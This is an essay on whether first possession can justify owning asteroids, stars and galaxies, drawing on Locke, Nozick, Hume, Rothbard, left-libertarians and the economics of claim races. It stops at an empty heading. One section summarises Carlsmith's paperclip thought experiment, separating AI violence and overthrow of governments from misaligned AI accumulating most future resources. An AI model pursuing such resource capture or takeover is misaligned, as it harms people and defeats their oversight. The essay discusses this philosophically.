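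### Whether surveying, fencing or landing is use

Nozick wonders whether someone could acquire land by surveying it from an aeroplane. Under such a rule, astronomers would own much of the Milky Way. Hume allowed that seeing a thing could sometimes be enough to acquire it, if it was hidden or hard to find, and he cited the maxim that a continent belongs to the nation that discovers it. European states once acted on that maxim by planting flags. According to White, governments later treated a flag as only a provisional claim, which lapsed unless real occupation soon followed. In 1959 the Soviet probe Lunik II scattered medallions bearing the Soviet coat of arms across the Moon, and Khrushchev announced that his country had established "priority" there. The Soviet Union later gave up any territorial claim.

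Whether fencing off a resource is enough to claim it is more contentious. Nozick supposes that someone who builds a fence around a territory owns only the fence and the ground beneath it. According to Mises Wire, the political theorist Anthony de Jasay holds that first possession consists in excluding others. Around a star, the fence would probably be a patrol of armed probes. On de Jasay's view, a company that could keep everyone else away from a star would own it even if it never used it, which makes it hard to distinguish owning a star from being able to defend one. Locke doesn't support this, because he holds that a fenced field that goes to waste is still open to anyone.

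Landing a probe is an intermediate case. Lancaster University's *Who owns the moon* suggests that if salvagers can take possession of a shipwreck with an undersea probe and a camera, perhaps a space probe could do the same for unclaimed land. The comparison is imperfect because a wreck, unlike unclaimed land, has clear boundaries. Friedman's *Property Rights in Space* suggests that landing on an asteroid might reasonably make it yours, much as mining law rewards prospectors, because information about what an asteroid contains is valuable and someone has to collect it. That would justify some reward for a prospector, though not obviously permanent ownership of the whole asteroid.

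Hume discusses an old puzzle that applies fairly well to probes. Two Greek colonies heard of an abandoned city, and each sent a messenger to check. The messengers found it empty and raced to claim it. The slower one, seeing that he would lose, threw his spear and stuck it in the gates before his rival arrived. Hume thought it impossible to say which colony owned the city, because neither touching the gates nor hitting them with a spear is really possession. He added that the race mattered only because the runners were acting as deputies for their colonies, and that taking possession requires an intention to become the owner. On this view, a probe could take possession of a place only on behalf of someone who meant to claim it.

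Sending a probe toward a star would probably give the sender no claim to the star before the probe arrives. Locke thought that a hunter already owned the hare he was chasing. Hume agreed that it would be unfair to snatch a hare that someone else had run to exhaustion, but saw nothing wrong in beating a man to an apple he was reaching for. The cases differ because the hunter has made the hare easier to catch, while reaching for the apple does nothing to it. The star is like the apple, because a probe's journey does nothing to it, however long and expensive the journey is.

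### Limits proposed for space

Wayne White, a space lawyer, would limit rights to the area that a facility occupies, plus a reasonable safety area around it, and end them when the activity stops. He argues that unlimited private claims could shut other people out of space just as effectively as national ones. White (2010) proposed that companies first file preliminary claims showing where they were working, and later complete these to obtain a deed. A new owner could not leave the site empty. In *Property and sovereignty in space* (2025), White writes that when an American owner sells to a foreign buyer, the machines must stay in place or the buyer must replace them.

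Rand Simberg, who writes about space policy, thinks a claim that small would never attract investors. In The New Atlantis in 2012, he supported a draft bill, the Space Settlement Prize Act, which would have the United States recognise very large claims by any private group that established a permanently inhabited settlement and ran regular transport open to any paying passenger. The first claim on the Moon could cover 600,000 square miles, about 4% of its surface, and the first on Mars about 6%. Each later claim would be 15% smaller than the one before, and nobody could hold two on the same body at once.

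Because the claims keep shrinking, even an endless series of them would cover only about 27% of the Moon (4% ÷ 0.15) and 40% of Mars. But a settler could claim the whole of any body with an area of less than a million square miles, which includes every known asteroid except Ceres.

This isn't really homesteading, because a lunar village would receive a territory the size of Alaska, nearly all of which its people had never touched. Simberg says the extra land is meant to raise money, so the settlers could sell plots to speculators on Earth and spend the proceeds on mining equipment. He compares this to the US government's land grants to railway companies. It may be a sensible way to pay for a settlement, but the case for it depends on the policy's benefits, and pointing to the settlers' labour doesn't answer someone who disputes those benefits.

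Rebecca Lowe, a philosopher who has worked on moral rights to property, starts from Locke but rejects permanent ownership. In Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights*, she argues that "first come, first served" leaves out too much. British colonists wronged Aboriginal Australians by ignoring their prior claims, but those claims rested on the land being their home and livelihood as well as on early arrival. She adds that landing a spacecraft on the Moon should not have given the Soviet Union permanent ownership of it. She proposes that people compete for temporary plots by paying rent, and keep the profit they make from using them.

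Lowe's scheme turns Locke's two limits into discounts on rent. A passage from her later work in Marginal Revolution's *How to allocate space rights?* (2024) describes partial rebates for uses that help relieve poverty, in the spirit of "enough and as good", or aid conservation, in the spirit of the rule against spoilage. Locke held that people had no right to things they let spoil, whereas a wasteful tenant under Lowe's scheme just pays the full rent. In Lowe and Milligan's *Can you own the moon?*, Tony Milligan objects that a seventeenth-century framework is unsuitable because the solar system is so unlike the Earth that it would need a new type of economy.

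### A probe at an empty star

One case shows how much these rules differ. A company launches a probe that can copy itself. The probe reaches an empty system with a star like the Sun, where no person has ever been. It breaks up a small asteroid and builds collectors that capture 1% of the star's light, or 4 × 10²⁴ watts, which is about 20 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

| Rule | What the company would own | For how long |
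|---|---|---|
| Locke | The collectors, the asteroid material in them and the light it puts to use | While it wastes nothing and leaves enough for others |
| Rothbard | The same, plus the orbits and a clear path to the light | For ever, even if it switches the collectors off |
| Nozick | An area he leaves undefined, or perhaps only the value added | While losing the use of it leaves nobody else worse off |
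| Hume | Either the 1% or the whole system, depending on the convention | As long as the convention lasts |
| White | The collectors and a safety area around each | Until the activity stops |
| Simberg's bill | Nothing, because nobody lives there | Not applicable |
| Lowe | Nothing for arriving first; a plot if it pays the rent | Until it has to compete for the plot again |

The company's 1% is hard to define. Its collectors move, so it can't own a fixed patch of space the way a farmer owns a field. Friedman proposes that people around a crowded star would own a slice of its light, measured as an angle, so anyone who moved a collector into the path of yours would violate your right. Alternatively, the company's share could follow Rothbard's rule for rivers. He thought the first user of flowing water should own a share of the flow in proportion to the rate of use, which here means 1% of the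 star's output, wherever the collectors are.

Rothbard argued that an airport built in empty country acquires the right to keep making the same amount of noise, and that people who later buy houses nearby have no grounds for complaint. By the same reasoning, the company would also have a right to keep casting its present shadow and giving off its present waste heat. Anyone who built further out would have to put up with both.

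White's safety areas could take up far more space than the collectors they protect. Suppose the collectors cover 1% of the space around the star, and each safety area extends 500 metres from the edge of a collector. If the collectors are round and a kilometre across, the safety areas would cover four times the collectors' own area, or 4% of the space around the star. If the company built the same total area out of collectors 100 metres across, the safety areas would cover 121 times the collectors' area, enough in principle to close off the whole star. White was thinking of lunar bases, where this hardly matters, but around a star the rule would give a company a legal reason to build smaller collectors.

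The claim would also grow beyond 1%. If the machines keep copying themselves, they will surround the star in fewer than seven doublings, and under Locke's or Rothbard's rule each new collector creates a new claim. Locke didn't worry about people claiming too much because he thought no man's labour could tame everything and no man could enjoy more than a small part. Self-copying machines remove the limit on labour, and computing removes the limit on enjoyment because there is always another calculation to run. The only limit left is Locke's proviso, and how much it protects people who arrive late is disputed.

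Locke's rule against spoilage might count against an owner who encloses a star and leaves it shining, just as it counts against a man who encloses land and lets the grass rot, because starlight that nobody captures is lost. She might reply that she is saving the star's fuel for a colder universe, where each joule would be more useful. Locke would probably let her pump the gas out and store it, since he allowed people to hoard gold on the grounds that it doesn't rot, but he would be less sympathetic if she simply waited. He judged America by the standards of English farming and concluded that most of it lay waste, although people lived there. A rule that takes land from anyone who isn't using it properly gives a lot of power to whoever defines proper use.

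Nozick's argument suggests that the company's title might instead be temporary. He describes someone who finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes all of it. At first nobody is worse off, because nobody else would have found it. As the years pass, it becomes more likely that someone else would have, and he suggests that this might justify limiting the finder's rights, such as her right to leave the substance to her heirs. If a rival's probe would have reached the star 500 years later, the company's title might reasonably last about 500 years.

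### Whose labour it would be

All of this assumes that work done by a company's probe counts as the company's own. Locke accepted that people could acquire things through others. He wrote that the grass his horse had bitten and the turf his servant had cut were his, at least where he had a right to them in common with other people. A probe that consumes an asteroid is similar to the horse, so its owner would seem to have the same kind of claim.

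The engineers who designed the probe might dispute the company's claim to the asteroid. Locke pointed out that a loaf of bread contains the work of the people who made the plough, the mill and the oven, as well as the ploughman's, and nearly all the human work in a distant collector would be design. The usual answer is that the engineers sold their labour. In Rothbard's example, Polk hires three people to move some logs, and they get their wages while he keeps the logs. But Polk had already bought the logs, and nobody sold the company an asteroid. To claim the asteroid on the grounds that it paid the engineers, the company needs a further principle, that people can sell in advance whatever title their work will create in unowned things. Locke's servant seems to have sold his title in this way, but designers who published their plans for free would not have.

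Rothbard's individualism slightly complicates the company's claim. In an argument about legal liability, he insists that only individuals act, not corporations. If so, the title would have to go to particular people, presumably the shareholders. They might have done nothing except buy shares, though Rothbard would say that this is enough because their money bought the labour and the equipment.

The remaining possibility is that the labour belongs to nobody. After 40 doublings, one probe has become about a trillion. If 10,000 engineers spent a year designing it, that comes to less than a tenth of a second of human work for each machine, which is uncomfortably close to the tomato juice in the sea. Nozick suggests that people may respect labour partly because it is unpleasant, and wonders whether the cartoon characters in *Yellow Submarine*, who leave a trail of flowers without trying, have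 a weaker claim to what they make. If effort is what earns the title, the company has earned almost nothing since launch. (If the AI running the probes could own its labour, the claim might be the AI's.)

Hume's principle of accession can explain why the company still owns the trillionth probe. People treat what comes from a person's property as hers, so a farmer owns the calves her cows produce whether or not she did any work. The same principle would cover copies of copies. But Hume restricted it to things that are minor compared with the property they are attached to, as a calf is compared with a herd, and a star is far greater than the solar collectors around it. So if the company has no labour of its own to point to and no convention in its favour, it would own every machine in the system, but the star would remain unowned.

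## Who could object when a resource has no owner

Most philosophical objections to first possession come from people who never had the resource and would now be shut out of it. No previous owner can object when someone claims a star that has never been owned, but the people shut out have the same complaint however empty the place was.

### Land that settlers called empty

European settlers often justified taking land by calling it empty or unused. John Winthrop, who became governor of Massachusetts, argued in 1629 that Native Americans had no full right to their land because they didn't fence it or keep cattle. Britain treated Australia as if it had belonged to nobody, and the High Court of Australia did not reject that doctrine until 1992. People already lived in both places, and the settlers drove many of them out.

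As far as anyone knows, a company that takes apart an asteroid displaces nobody. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says it matters a great deal that such places really are uninhabited, but he warns against pretending that the resemblance to colonialism has disappeared. Part of the resemblance is that settlers also judged for themselves whether land was empty, and stood to gain if it was.

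Property titles in space could also have a cleaner history than those on Earth. *The Problem of Property* (2024) argues that claims based on first labour or first use have no value without historical accuracy. Few land titles on Earth would pass that test, because people have taken most land by force at some point. In space, a probe could record its arrival, and a public register could list every later sale.

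An accurate record would show who came first, but not that coming first was enough to justify ownership. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation*, points out that everything people own is made of something that once had no private owner. He asks why the first person to make it private was not stealing what everyone should have held in common. For most land, the people who could have answered are long dead. Nobody has taken any of the stars yet, so people can still object before anyone does, and nobody would lose a home if the objectors won.

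### Duties that nobody agreed to

If a company takes ownership of an unowned asteroid, everyone else acquires a duty to keep off it. They were free to land there before, and the company never asked them to give up that freedom. Samuel Pufendorf thought that nobody could impose such a duty on an equal without consent, and Allan Gibbard has more recently defended a similar view. Immanuel Kant also denied that one person's will could bind everyone else, but he thought a state could make property rightful because its laws unite the wills of its citizens. Jeremy Waldron, who calls the unilateral imposition of such duties "radically unfamiliar", argues that genuine property rights require fair political institutions.

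In *Imposing Duties and Original Appropriation*, Bas van der Vossen tries to answer them on Locke's behalf. He notes that the objection applies equally whether the world starts out unowned or commonly owned. The company couldn't meet it by leaving plenty for others or by paying them, because the complaint is about its authority over other people, and nobody gains authority over people just by giving them money.

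His answer uses the example of a man growing his hair. Andy has shaved his head, and then he lets his hair grow back. Beth now has a duty not to touch the hair, although she never agreed to one. This doesn't make Andy her ruler, because she already had a duty not to touch him without permission and he has only changed what there is to touch. Van der Vossen thinks that taking an unowned thing works the same way. Compare two descriptions:

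- If Andy appropriates an asteroid, Beth acquires a duty to respect him as its owner.
- Beth has a duty to respect Andy as the owner of an asteroid if he appropriates it.

In the first description, Andy creates a duty for Beth where she had none. In the second, each already had a conditional duty to the other, and Andy's work meets the condition of Beth's. If the second is right, the earlier conditional duty fully justifies what Beth now owes Andy, and his work only triggers it.

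To show that people have this conditional duty, Van der Vossen argues that people need secure control over things to survive and pursue their own projects, and that societies with property rights are far more prosperous. He adds that people need to be able to acquire things without waiting for everyone's consent, which would never come, or for a legitimate government, which people in failed states don't have. He thinks these interests are strong enough to justify the duty, provided nobody ends up unable to acquire any property.

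Spafford (2020), in *Does Initial Appropriation Create New Obligations?*, replies that the comparison with hair fails. Beth was always forbidden to touch Andy's hair, even when he had none, so when he grew it he gave her an opportunity to break the rule but added no new one. But she was free to use the asteroid until he took it. One might object that Andy's hair also takes something from her, since it fills space through which she could once have moved her hand. Spafford answers that she is still permitted to move her hand through the empty space, even though the hair makes this impossible, and that she was never permitted to push her hand through someone's hair.

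Spafford's distinction is useful in space. Nobody was ever free to ram someone else's machine, so a company that puts a solar collector in orbit forbids nothing that was previously allowed. It does take away a freedom others had if it also claims the empty orbit next to the collector, or the star. Van der Vossen accepts something similar for simple occupation, where someone who takes shelter in a place has a right to use it only while she is using it. Van der Vossen needs the conditional duty to get from that temporary right to lasting ownership.

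That further step becomes harder to defend as the claim gets bigger. People need tools, a home and some savings, but it is much harder to see why anyone needs permanent control of a second star. Van der Vossen also admits that someone could describe a right to rule other people in the same conditional form. He rejects such a right because not everyone could enjoy it at once, whereas everyone can own property at once. A right to take the whole Sun would fail this test. There are at least a hundred billion reachable stars for each person alive, so a right to take one distant star would pass, but only if early claimants stopped at one.

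Anna Stilz, who defends a Kantian view, says that property duties bind only people who live under the same legitimate political authority. One country's government could then tell its own citizens to respect a company's title to an asteroid, but citizens of other countries would have no duty to do so. That result seems reasonable for an asteroid, though van der Vossen counts it against the theory in general because it leaves people's property unprotected against foreigners.

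### People who arrive later

Locke's proviso requires anyone who takes an unowned resource to leave enough and as good for others. This seems to protect people who come later, but read strictly, it prevents anyone from owning anything. Nozick explains why by reasoning backwards. Suppose that Zoe arrives and finds nothing left to take. Then Yusuf, who took the last piece, broke the proviso. But in that case the person before him left nothing that Yusuf could rightfully take, so she broke it too, and so on back to the first taker. The same problem could arise in space, because the number of reachable stars is finite and someone could one day find none left to take.

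Nozick's weaker proviso avoids this result because lost chances to become an owner don't count. It forbids taking a thing only if losing the use of it leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been, which depends on what "otherwise" means. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* describes a range of views on what limits apply to taking. Rothbard and a few others put no limit on it. Nozick compares the outcome with a world in which nobody uses or appropriates the resource. Others require that everyone have enough to live well, or enough to govern their own lives. Egalitarians require equal shares by value, or equal opportunities for well-being.

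*You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* concludes that nobody has ever successfully appropriated a natural resource. It compares an owner's claims with the nearest possible world in which that owner never existed, where people could have used whatever the owner now keeps from them.

The choice makes an enormous difference. Suppose that a company takes all the light of a distant star like the Sun, and that eight billion people have an equal moral claim to the value of natural resources. An equal share of the star would be

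4 × 10²⁶ watts ÷ 8 × 10⁹ people = 5 × 10¹⁶ watts each,

which is thousands of times as much power as all of humanity uses today.

| What the company's claim is compared with | What an outsider could demand |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because taking has no limit | Nothing |
| Nobody using the star | Nothing, unless the claim takes away something she already had |
| Everyone having enough | Nothing, while she has enough from other sources |
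| Everyone having an equal share by value | The value of 5 × 10¹⁶ watts of starlight |
| The company never having existed | Whatever she could then have got from the star |

Cohen objected that Nozick's comparison lets owners keep nearly all the gains. If the company earned $8 trillion a year from the star and gave every person on Earth one dollar, everyone would be better off than if nobody had touched the star, and the company would still keep 99.9% of the money. Under Nozick's rule, it wouldn't have to pay even the dollar. Nozick concedes his baseline is so low that the proviso would matter only in something like a catastrophe.

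Nozick sometimes asks instead whether private property as a whole leaves anyone worse off than a system in which everyone may use what they like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism* objects that this test doesn't fit his theory, which judges particular acts of taking. To defend its claim to a star, the company would then have to show that the claim itself harmed nobody, not just that markets make people rich.

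Nozick's proviso keeps applying after the first claim. A man who owns one of many water holes in a desert may charge what he likes, but not if all the others dry up. Nor may anyone buy up all the drinkable water if she wouldn't have been allowed to take it all at the start. But the proviso might not protect people in the very distant future, when most stars have burned out and a few owners hold the remaining fuel. Nozick says the case would be different if the man's water hole survived because of special precautions he had taken. An owner who pumped gas out of a star and stored it for later would have taken such precautions, so she might be free to charge whatever she liked.

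The best reply on behalf of early claimants is that latecomers often have no right to an equal share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people on an island. If they arrive together, an equal split is obviously fair. But if one came earlier, cultivated two-thirds of the island, left more than enough for the other to make a living, and is willing to trade, it would probably be wrong for the newcomer to demand half. The example is persuasive partly because the first settler farmed the land she kept and left the rest open. Her case would be much weaker if she had farmed one field and claimed the whole island.

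The newcomer might also have chosen to sail earlier, but people born in a thousand years cannot choose to be born sooner, so blaming them for being late would be unfair. They also make it harder to divide the star's output equally. If the population grows tenfold, an equal share falls to 5 × 10¹⁵ watts, and somebody has to decide whether the first eight billion may keep what they have already used.

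The economist Israel Kirzner argued that people who discover a resource in effect create it, so latecomers lose nothing that would have existed without the discoverers. That might be true of a company that found a way to get energy from dark matter, but it is much less plausible for a star, which astronomers may have catalogued centuries before anyone sent a probe.

### Whether nature already belongs to everyone

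Left-libertarians agree with Nozick that people own themselves but hold that natural resources belong to everyone in some equal way. Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka, in *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, describe four versions:

- anyone may use natural resources, but nobody may become their owner;
- people need collective approval to use resources, or at least to become their owners;
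- anyone may take resources but must pay everyone an equal share of what the rights would fetch in a competitive market;
- anyone may take resources as long as everyone still has an equally valuable opportunity for a good life.

Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, argues for starting with nature because nobody makes anything from nothing, so anyone's title to a product can be no better than the titles to its materials. He reads "enough and as good" to mean that once everything has an owner, each person is due an equal portion of the value of natural resources. Owners must pay that value into a global fund, he says, as redress for shutting people out of things they would otherwise be free to use. On this view, a company that owned its first probe outright would still owe money for nearly all of the fleet the probe built, because the metal came from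 asteroids.

One may ask why everyone should own the asteroids. Vallentyne and colleagues accept that self-ownership doesn't imply equal ownership of nature, which they treat as a separate principle. Anyone who finds it mysterious how landing on a planet could make it yours should also find it mysterious how being born in another galaxy could give you a share of it.

*Original Ownership of the Earth* (Risse 2008) explores a secular case for the view that humankind collectively owns the Earth. *A Critique of the "Common Ownership of the Earth" Thesis* (Abizadeh 2013) sets out the argument as Risse later developed it. The argument is that people need the Earth's resources to survive, that meeting basic needs is morally important, and that nobody can claim credit for resources that exist without human effort. Risse concludes that everyone has a right to use some of these resources to meet basic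 needs. Nobody can claim credit for the stars either, but nobody needs another galaxy to survive, so the argument gives people a strong claim to water and soil but a weak one to most of space.

Abizadeh doubts that a right to meet one's needs counts as ownership, since owners can normally keep others out. He would call it a moral limit on any system of property. He also thinks that states should not use their power to entrench large inequalities. Critics of first possession could likewise object to laws that gave one company a galaxy, and they would not have to prove that humanity already owned it.

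Joint ownership would give everyone a say in how resources are used and, in its simplest form, a veto. Mises Wire's *G.A. Cohen, the Rothbardian-Hoppean Marxist?* quotes Cohen's remark that people can do virtually nothing without using parts of the external world. If they need everyone's permission to use it, owning themselves does them little good. Cohen illustrated the problem with two people, Able and Infirm, who jointly own all the land. Only Able can produce food, but he needs Infirm's agreement to use the land, so Infirm can bargain for a large part of the harvest without doing any work.

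With eight billion owners, each of them could bargain in this way, and agreement would be almost impossible even if hardly anyone tried. Suppose that each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing a proposal, independently of everyone else. The chance that all of them accepted would be

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(8 × 10⁹) ≈ e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that small children can vote, and it leaves out everyone not yet born.

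On Earth, a universal veto would be absurd, because people would starve while they waited for permission to eat. In space, the result would be less drastic, since a deadlock over a distant galaxy would only leave it as it is now, but a permanent deadlock would still be a great waste. Abizadeh points out that joint owners don't need unanimity and could decide by majority vote, perhaps with a guaranteed right for each person to use what she needs. That would remove the veto, but someone would have to run the vote and enforce the result.

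Risse also objects to dividing resources equally, arguing that there is no common measure of their value. Abizadeh replies that people can often tell which of two divisions is more equal without an exact measure. Divisions of starlight are easier to compare than divisions of farmland because people can measure starlight in watts, but they would still have to decide how much more a nearby star is worth than a remote one.

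### Claimants nobody has detected

The idea that humanity owns the stars raises the question of whom humans would be entitled to exclude. Abizadeh asks this about Risse's view that humans co-own the Earth. Risse's co-owners may not exclude one another, so Abizadeh concludes that they could exclude only non-humans. Around other stars, those non-humans might include civilisations that have never heard of humanity.

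Nobody has found an alien civilisation, but astronomers see distant places as they were long ago. Light from a galaxy a billion light years away took about a billion years to reach us, and a probe sent there today would take more than a billion years to arrive. By then, what its owners knew at launch would be more than two billion years out of date. Life on Earth was only microscopic two billion years ago, so a civilisation could develop in that time. Even an up-to-date view could be misleading, because a civilisation saving its fuel until the universe is colder might be hard to detect.

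The best answer is that the mere possibility of an alien claim can't give anyone a veto. If it could, nobody, including aliens, could ever use anything. But this supports only going ahead carefully, not a permanent title. A probe could search a system before building there, and its owners could agree to give way if an earlier user turned up. They would have much more reason to hesitate before dismantling a planet than before parking a collector in orbit, because they could move the collector.

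Suppose an alien probe landed on the Moon more than four billion years ago, before there was life on Earth, and its owners now came to claim the solar system. People might reasonably agree to leave the probe alone, but they would not agree to pay the aliens rent for using the Sun. Anyone who thinks a human probe could acquire an entire star system by arriving first has to explain why the aliens' claim would fail.

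### Carlsmith's paperclip lovers

Carlsmith's essay is about people who lose out on unclaimed resources even though nobody has robbed them. Its title refers to an imaginary AI, common in discussions of AI risk, whose only goal is to make paperclips and which kills everyone for their atoms. Carlsmith separates two fears that this story combines. One is that AI systems would kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that systems with the wrong values would gain most of the power and use the future's resources for something worthless.

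Carlsmith considers the fear about resources by itself by imagining a society much like ours with one extra group of people, who like paperclips. The group appeared in the 1960s and has grown since. Its members are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, but they mostly want to use their own money to make paperclips. They stack boxes of them in their gardens and garages, and the richer ones own warehouses. He thinks a liberal society should leave them alone, as it does people who collect stamps or listen to noise music.

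Now suppose they are also cleverer, more productive and better organised than almost everyone else. Their work makes other people richer and healthier, and every deal they make is voluntary, well informed and good for both sides. But they own a growing share of capital and have growing political influence, all of it gained openly. Analysts predict that within a few decades they will be more powerful than all other groups combined and will largely determine humanity's future. Carlsmith also asks readers to suppose that they will never turn on anyone. Everybody else will keep a secure private domain, very large by today's standards, in which to pursue other things, but most of the future's resources will become paperclips.

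Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. But he says it is a very different kind of wrong, if it is one, from killing people and taking their things, because distant galaxies are not "in any meaningful sense, 'ours'". He compares the dispute to two countries racing to settle uninhabited territory, rather than to one country defending itself against an invader. People may use force against someone who breaks into their homes to kill them, but they become the aggressors if they use it in the same way against someone who is merely ahead of them in a fair competition. He adds that if differences in values were enough to justify violence, the result would be either endless violence or no differences left.

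This is a good argument against treating every rival for the stars as an invader, but it doesn't show that the paperclip lovers would own the galaxies they reached. If a galaxy isn't ours before anyone gets there, it isn't theirs either, and a late arrival who settles around an untouched star is not invading them. Carlsmith specifies that all their transactions are fair, but nobody can buy an unclaimed galaxy, so fair dealing on Earth doesn't settle how they should acquire one. Before the competition starts, a society could also limit how much unclaimed matter any group may take without committing theft. Carlsmith leaves open whether a society could tax rich paperclip lovers to help people who want something else, and he wonders why the political system in his story lets them take so much.

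### How much a first claim can justify

The company whose probe reached an empty star and captured 1% of its light can fairly insist that nobody damage or seize its collectors, and probably also that nobody shade them while they are running. A ban on shading takes away a freedom that other people had, but they lose little while most of the space around the star is open, and nobody could safely build anything without the ban.

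The company has a much weaker case for keeping the same place after it switches the collectors off. Practical reasons, such as the need to repay investors, might justify giving it control for a fixed term of years or centuries, but not permanent ownership. Arriving first gives it no good claim to the other 99% of the light. The company wronged nobody by coming, because the system was empty, but that doesn't show that everyone else must stay away for ever.

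However, protecting only what the company uses would not limit it for long, because its machines copy themselves and each new collector would be protected as soon as it was running. Unless another rule capped its share, the company could acquire the whole star by building faster than anyone else.

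## How first-come rules lead to races and waste

A rule that awards a star to whoever builds there first gives everyone a reason to hurry. If several companies could reach the same star, each would spend money to beat the others, and none of that spending would increase the energy the star produces. Economists call this loss rent dissipation. Rent is the part of a resource's value that comes from the resource itself rather than from anyone's work on it, and competitors dissipate it by spending it on the contest. In the worst case they spend all of it, leaving the winner no richer than if the resource had never existed.

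### A race for one asteroid

The economist Dean Lueck modelled such races in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (1995), and *Property Law* (Lueck and Miceli, 2004) gives the formulas. Suppose an asteroid can yield R a year, R grows at a rate g as demand rises, and claiming the asteroid costs a single payment of C. The interest rate, r, is higher than g.

Take first a secure owner, who knows that nobody can get there before her. If she waits another year, she gives up that year's yield, R, but she also keeps C for another year and earns rC in interest. She should therefore start when

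R = rC.

The growth rate doesn't appear, because the yield grows just as fast whether or not she is there to collect it.

Racers can't wait that long. The right to a yield that starts at R and grows forever is worth R/(r − g), so a claim makes a profit as soon as this exceeds C. If one racer planned to claim any later than that, another could go slightly sooner and still profit. With equal rivals, the process stops only at the point where the profit is zero:

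R = (r − g)C.

Now let C be 100, r be 5% and g be 3%, and count the years from the moment the racers start.

| | Racers | Secure owner |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the claim | 0 | 30.5 |
| Yearly yield at that point | 2 | 5 |
| Value of all later yields | 100 | 250 |
| Cost of claiming | 100 | 100 |
| Profit when claiming | 0 | 150 |
| The same profit, valued in year 0 | 0 | 33 |

The race starts about 30 years early and uses up the whole gain. Throughout those years, the winner's 100 would have earned more in a bank. If AI made both rates ten times higher, the race would start only three years early but would still use up the whole gain.

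David Haddock makes the same point with farms in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (1986). A farmer's labour and equipment earn 200 a year in the East. On an empty plot in the West they would earn less now, but the amount rises by ten each year. The best time to move is the year it reaches 200. But someone will move a year earlier and lose ten to get the land, someone else will move a year before that, and so on. At a discount rate of 10%, the first settler arrives ten years too soon, when the plot earns only 100, and the early losses exactly cancel the later gains.

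The waste takes another form if people can own only what they have already extracted, as with oil or wild animals. Lueck and Miceli call this the rule of capture. Two parties pumping gas out of the same star would each have a reason to pump fast, because the other could take whatever was left, and neither could save fuel for a colder universe. Light collectors could cause similar waste if newcomers could build closer to the star and shade everyone else. Once the collectors block all the light, adding another only moves light from one party to another. Lueck and Miceli's formula for shared resources then implies that n equal parties use up resources worth a fraction (n − 1)/n of the light's value competing for it, which is half with two parties and 90% with ten. The ban on shading, which seemed reasonable as a matter of fairness, would also prevent this waste, but parties would still race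 to put up the first collectors.

### When a race wastes less

Racers lose everything only if they are evenly matched. Suppose the leading company can claim the asteroid for less than its nearest rival, whose cost is still 100. The leader still has to act in year 0, just before the rival would, but it keeps the difference between its cost and the rival's.

| Leader's cost | When it would start if secure | Gain if secure | Gain in the race | Share lost |
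|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Year 30.5 | 33 | 0 | 100% |
| 90 | Year 27 | 35 | 10 | 71% |
| 70 | Year 19 | 41 | 30 | 27% |
| 40 | Year 0 | 60 | 60 | 0% |

A company with a cost of 40 would have chosen year 0 anyway, so having a rival doesn't change its choice. Lueck and Miceli add that if everyone knows everyone else's costs, the weaker parties may not enter, because they can see they would lose.

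A race wastes least when one party is so far ahead that nobody challenges it, but that party then gets everything. Companies can also spend money to gain such a lead. If rivals can buy or copy whatever lets the leader make claims at low cost, they become equals again, and the race is as wasteful as any between equals. In space, companies might therefore do much of their racing before anyone launches anything, by spending on chips, AI research and launch equipment.

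Differences between the resources can help too. *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource*, a study of water rights in the western United States, found no reason to expect the rent to disappear even when settlers rushed to claim water, because they could see which sites were best and others recognised their claims. The settlers still built too many canals, but only because they overestimated how much water the streams carried. Stars also differ in ways that people can observe from a distance, but getting others to recognise claims to them would be harder.

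Shortening the title would weaken the incentive to hurry. With the numbers above, a title that lasted 25.5 years would make racers wait until the ideal year, because 25.5 years of yield would then be worth exactly 100. The remaining 150 would go to whoever controlled the asteroid next, unless the title's expiry set off another race. No government would know the numbers this precisely. Haddock makes the same complaint about patents, which at the time lasted 17 years no matter what the invention had cost.

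Haddock accepts first possession, with a time limit, for things nobody has discovered yet, because it is hard to sell or assign something nobody can describe. That might cover an unknown deposit inside an asteroid. It doesn't cover the Moon, his example of a resource people can define before they exploit it, and it wouldn't cover a star that astronomers can already see. For such resources he would rather have a government take title and auction it, but he notes that governments would then compete for title. That competition hasn't begun around other stars, whereas on Earth wars had settled most of it by the time anyone held an auction.

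### Homesteads and land runs

The best-known historical example is the American West, where the Homestead Act of 1862 gave public land to people who settled and farmed it. Anderson and Hill (1990), in *The Race for Property Rights*, criticised homesteading as a wasteful race. According to Friedman, the two economists had argued in earlier work that premature settlement may have used up a large part of the value of American land.

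According to Lueck and Miceli, Douglas Allen disagreed in 1991, arguing that racing had wasted very little. He also thought the government had a good reason not to auction the land, because buyers bid less for land that the government can't protect. If he is right, some of what looks like waste was necessary to get people to occupy the frontier. A government with no forces near a distant star would have a similar reason to let settlers claim it.

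In the Oklahoma land run of 22 April 1889, about 50,000 people rushed to claim land that the government had just opened, according to True West, a history magazine. By sunset, Guthrie and Oklahoma City had 10,000 or more settlers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau (2024). Many people, who became known as Sooners, had sneaked in before the start and taken the best plots.

After several more land runs, officials stopped holding them. Kevin Cook writes in *Oklahoma's Land Lottery* (2018) that they wanted to avoid the wild scrambles and lawlessness of the earlier openings. In the summer of 1901, nearly 170,000 people went to two land offices to enter a lottery, and officials drew about 6,500 names, or one in 26. In 1906 the government sold about 500,000 more acres by sealed bids, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *1889 Oklahoma Land Rush*.

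These figures show that a fixed starting date stops people from legally settling years too early, but leaves them competing over minutes and rewards cheating. They don't measure how much value the runs destroyed. A treaty that set a date for launching probes would also reward small head starts and cheating. If two probes were equally fast, one that secretly left a month early would arrive a month before the other, even after a journey of a million years.

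### Hanson's colonisation model

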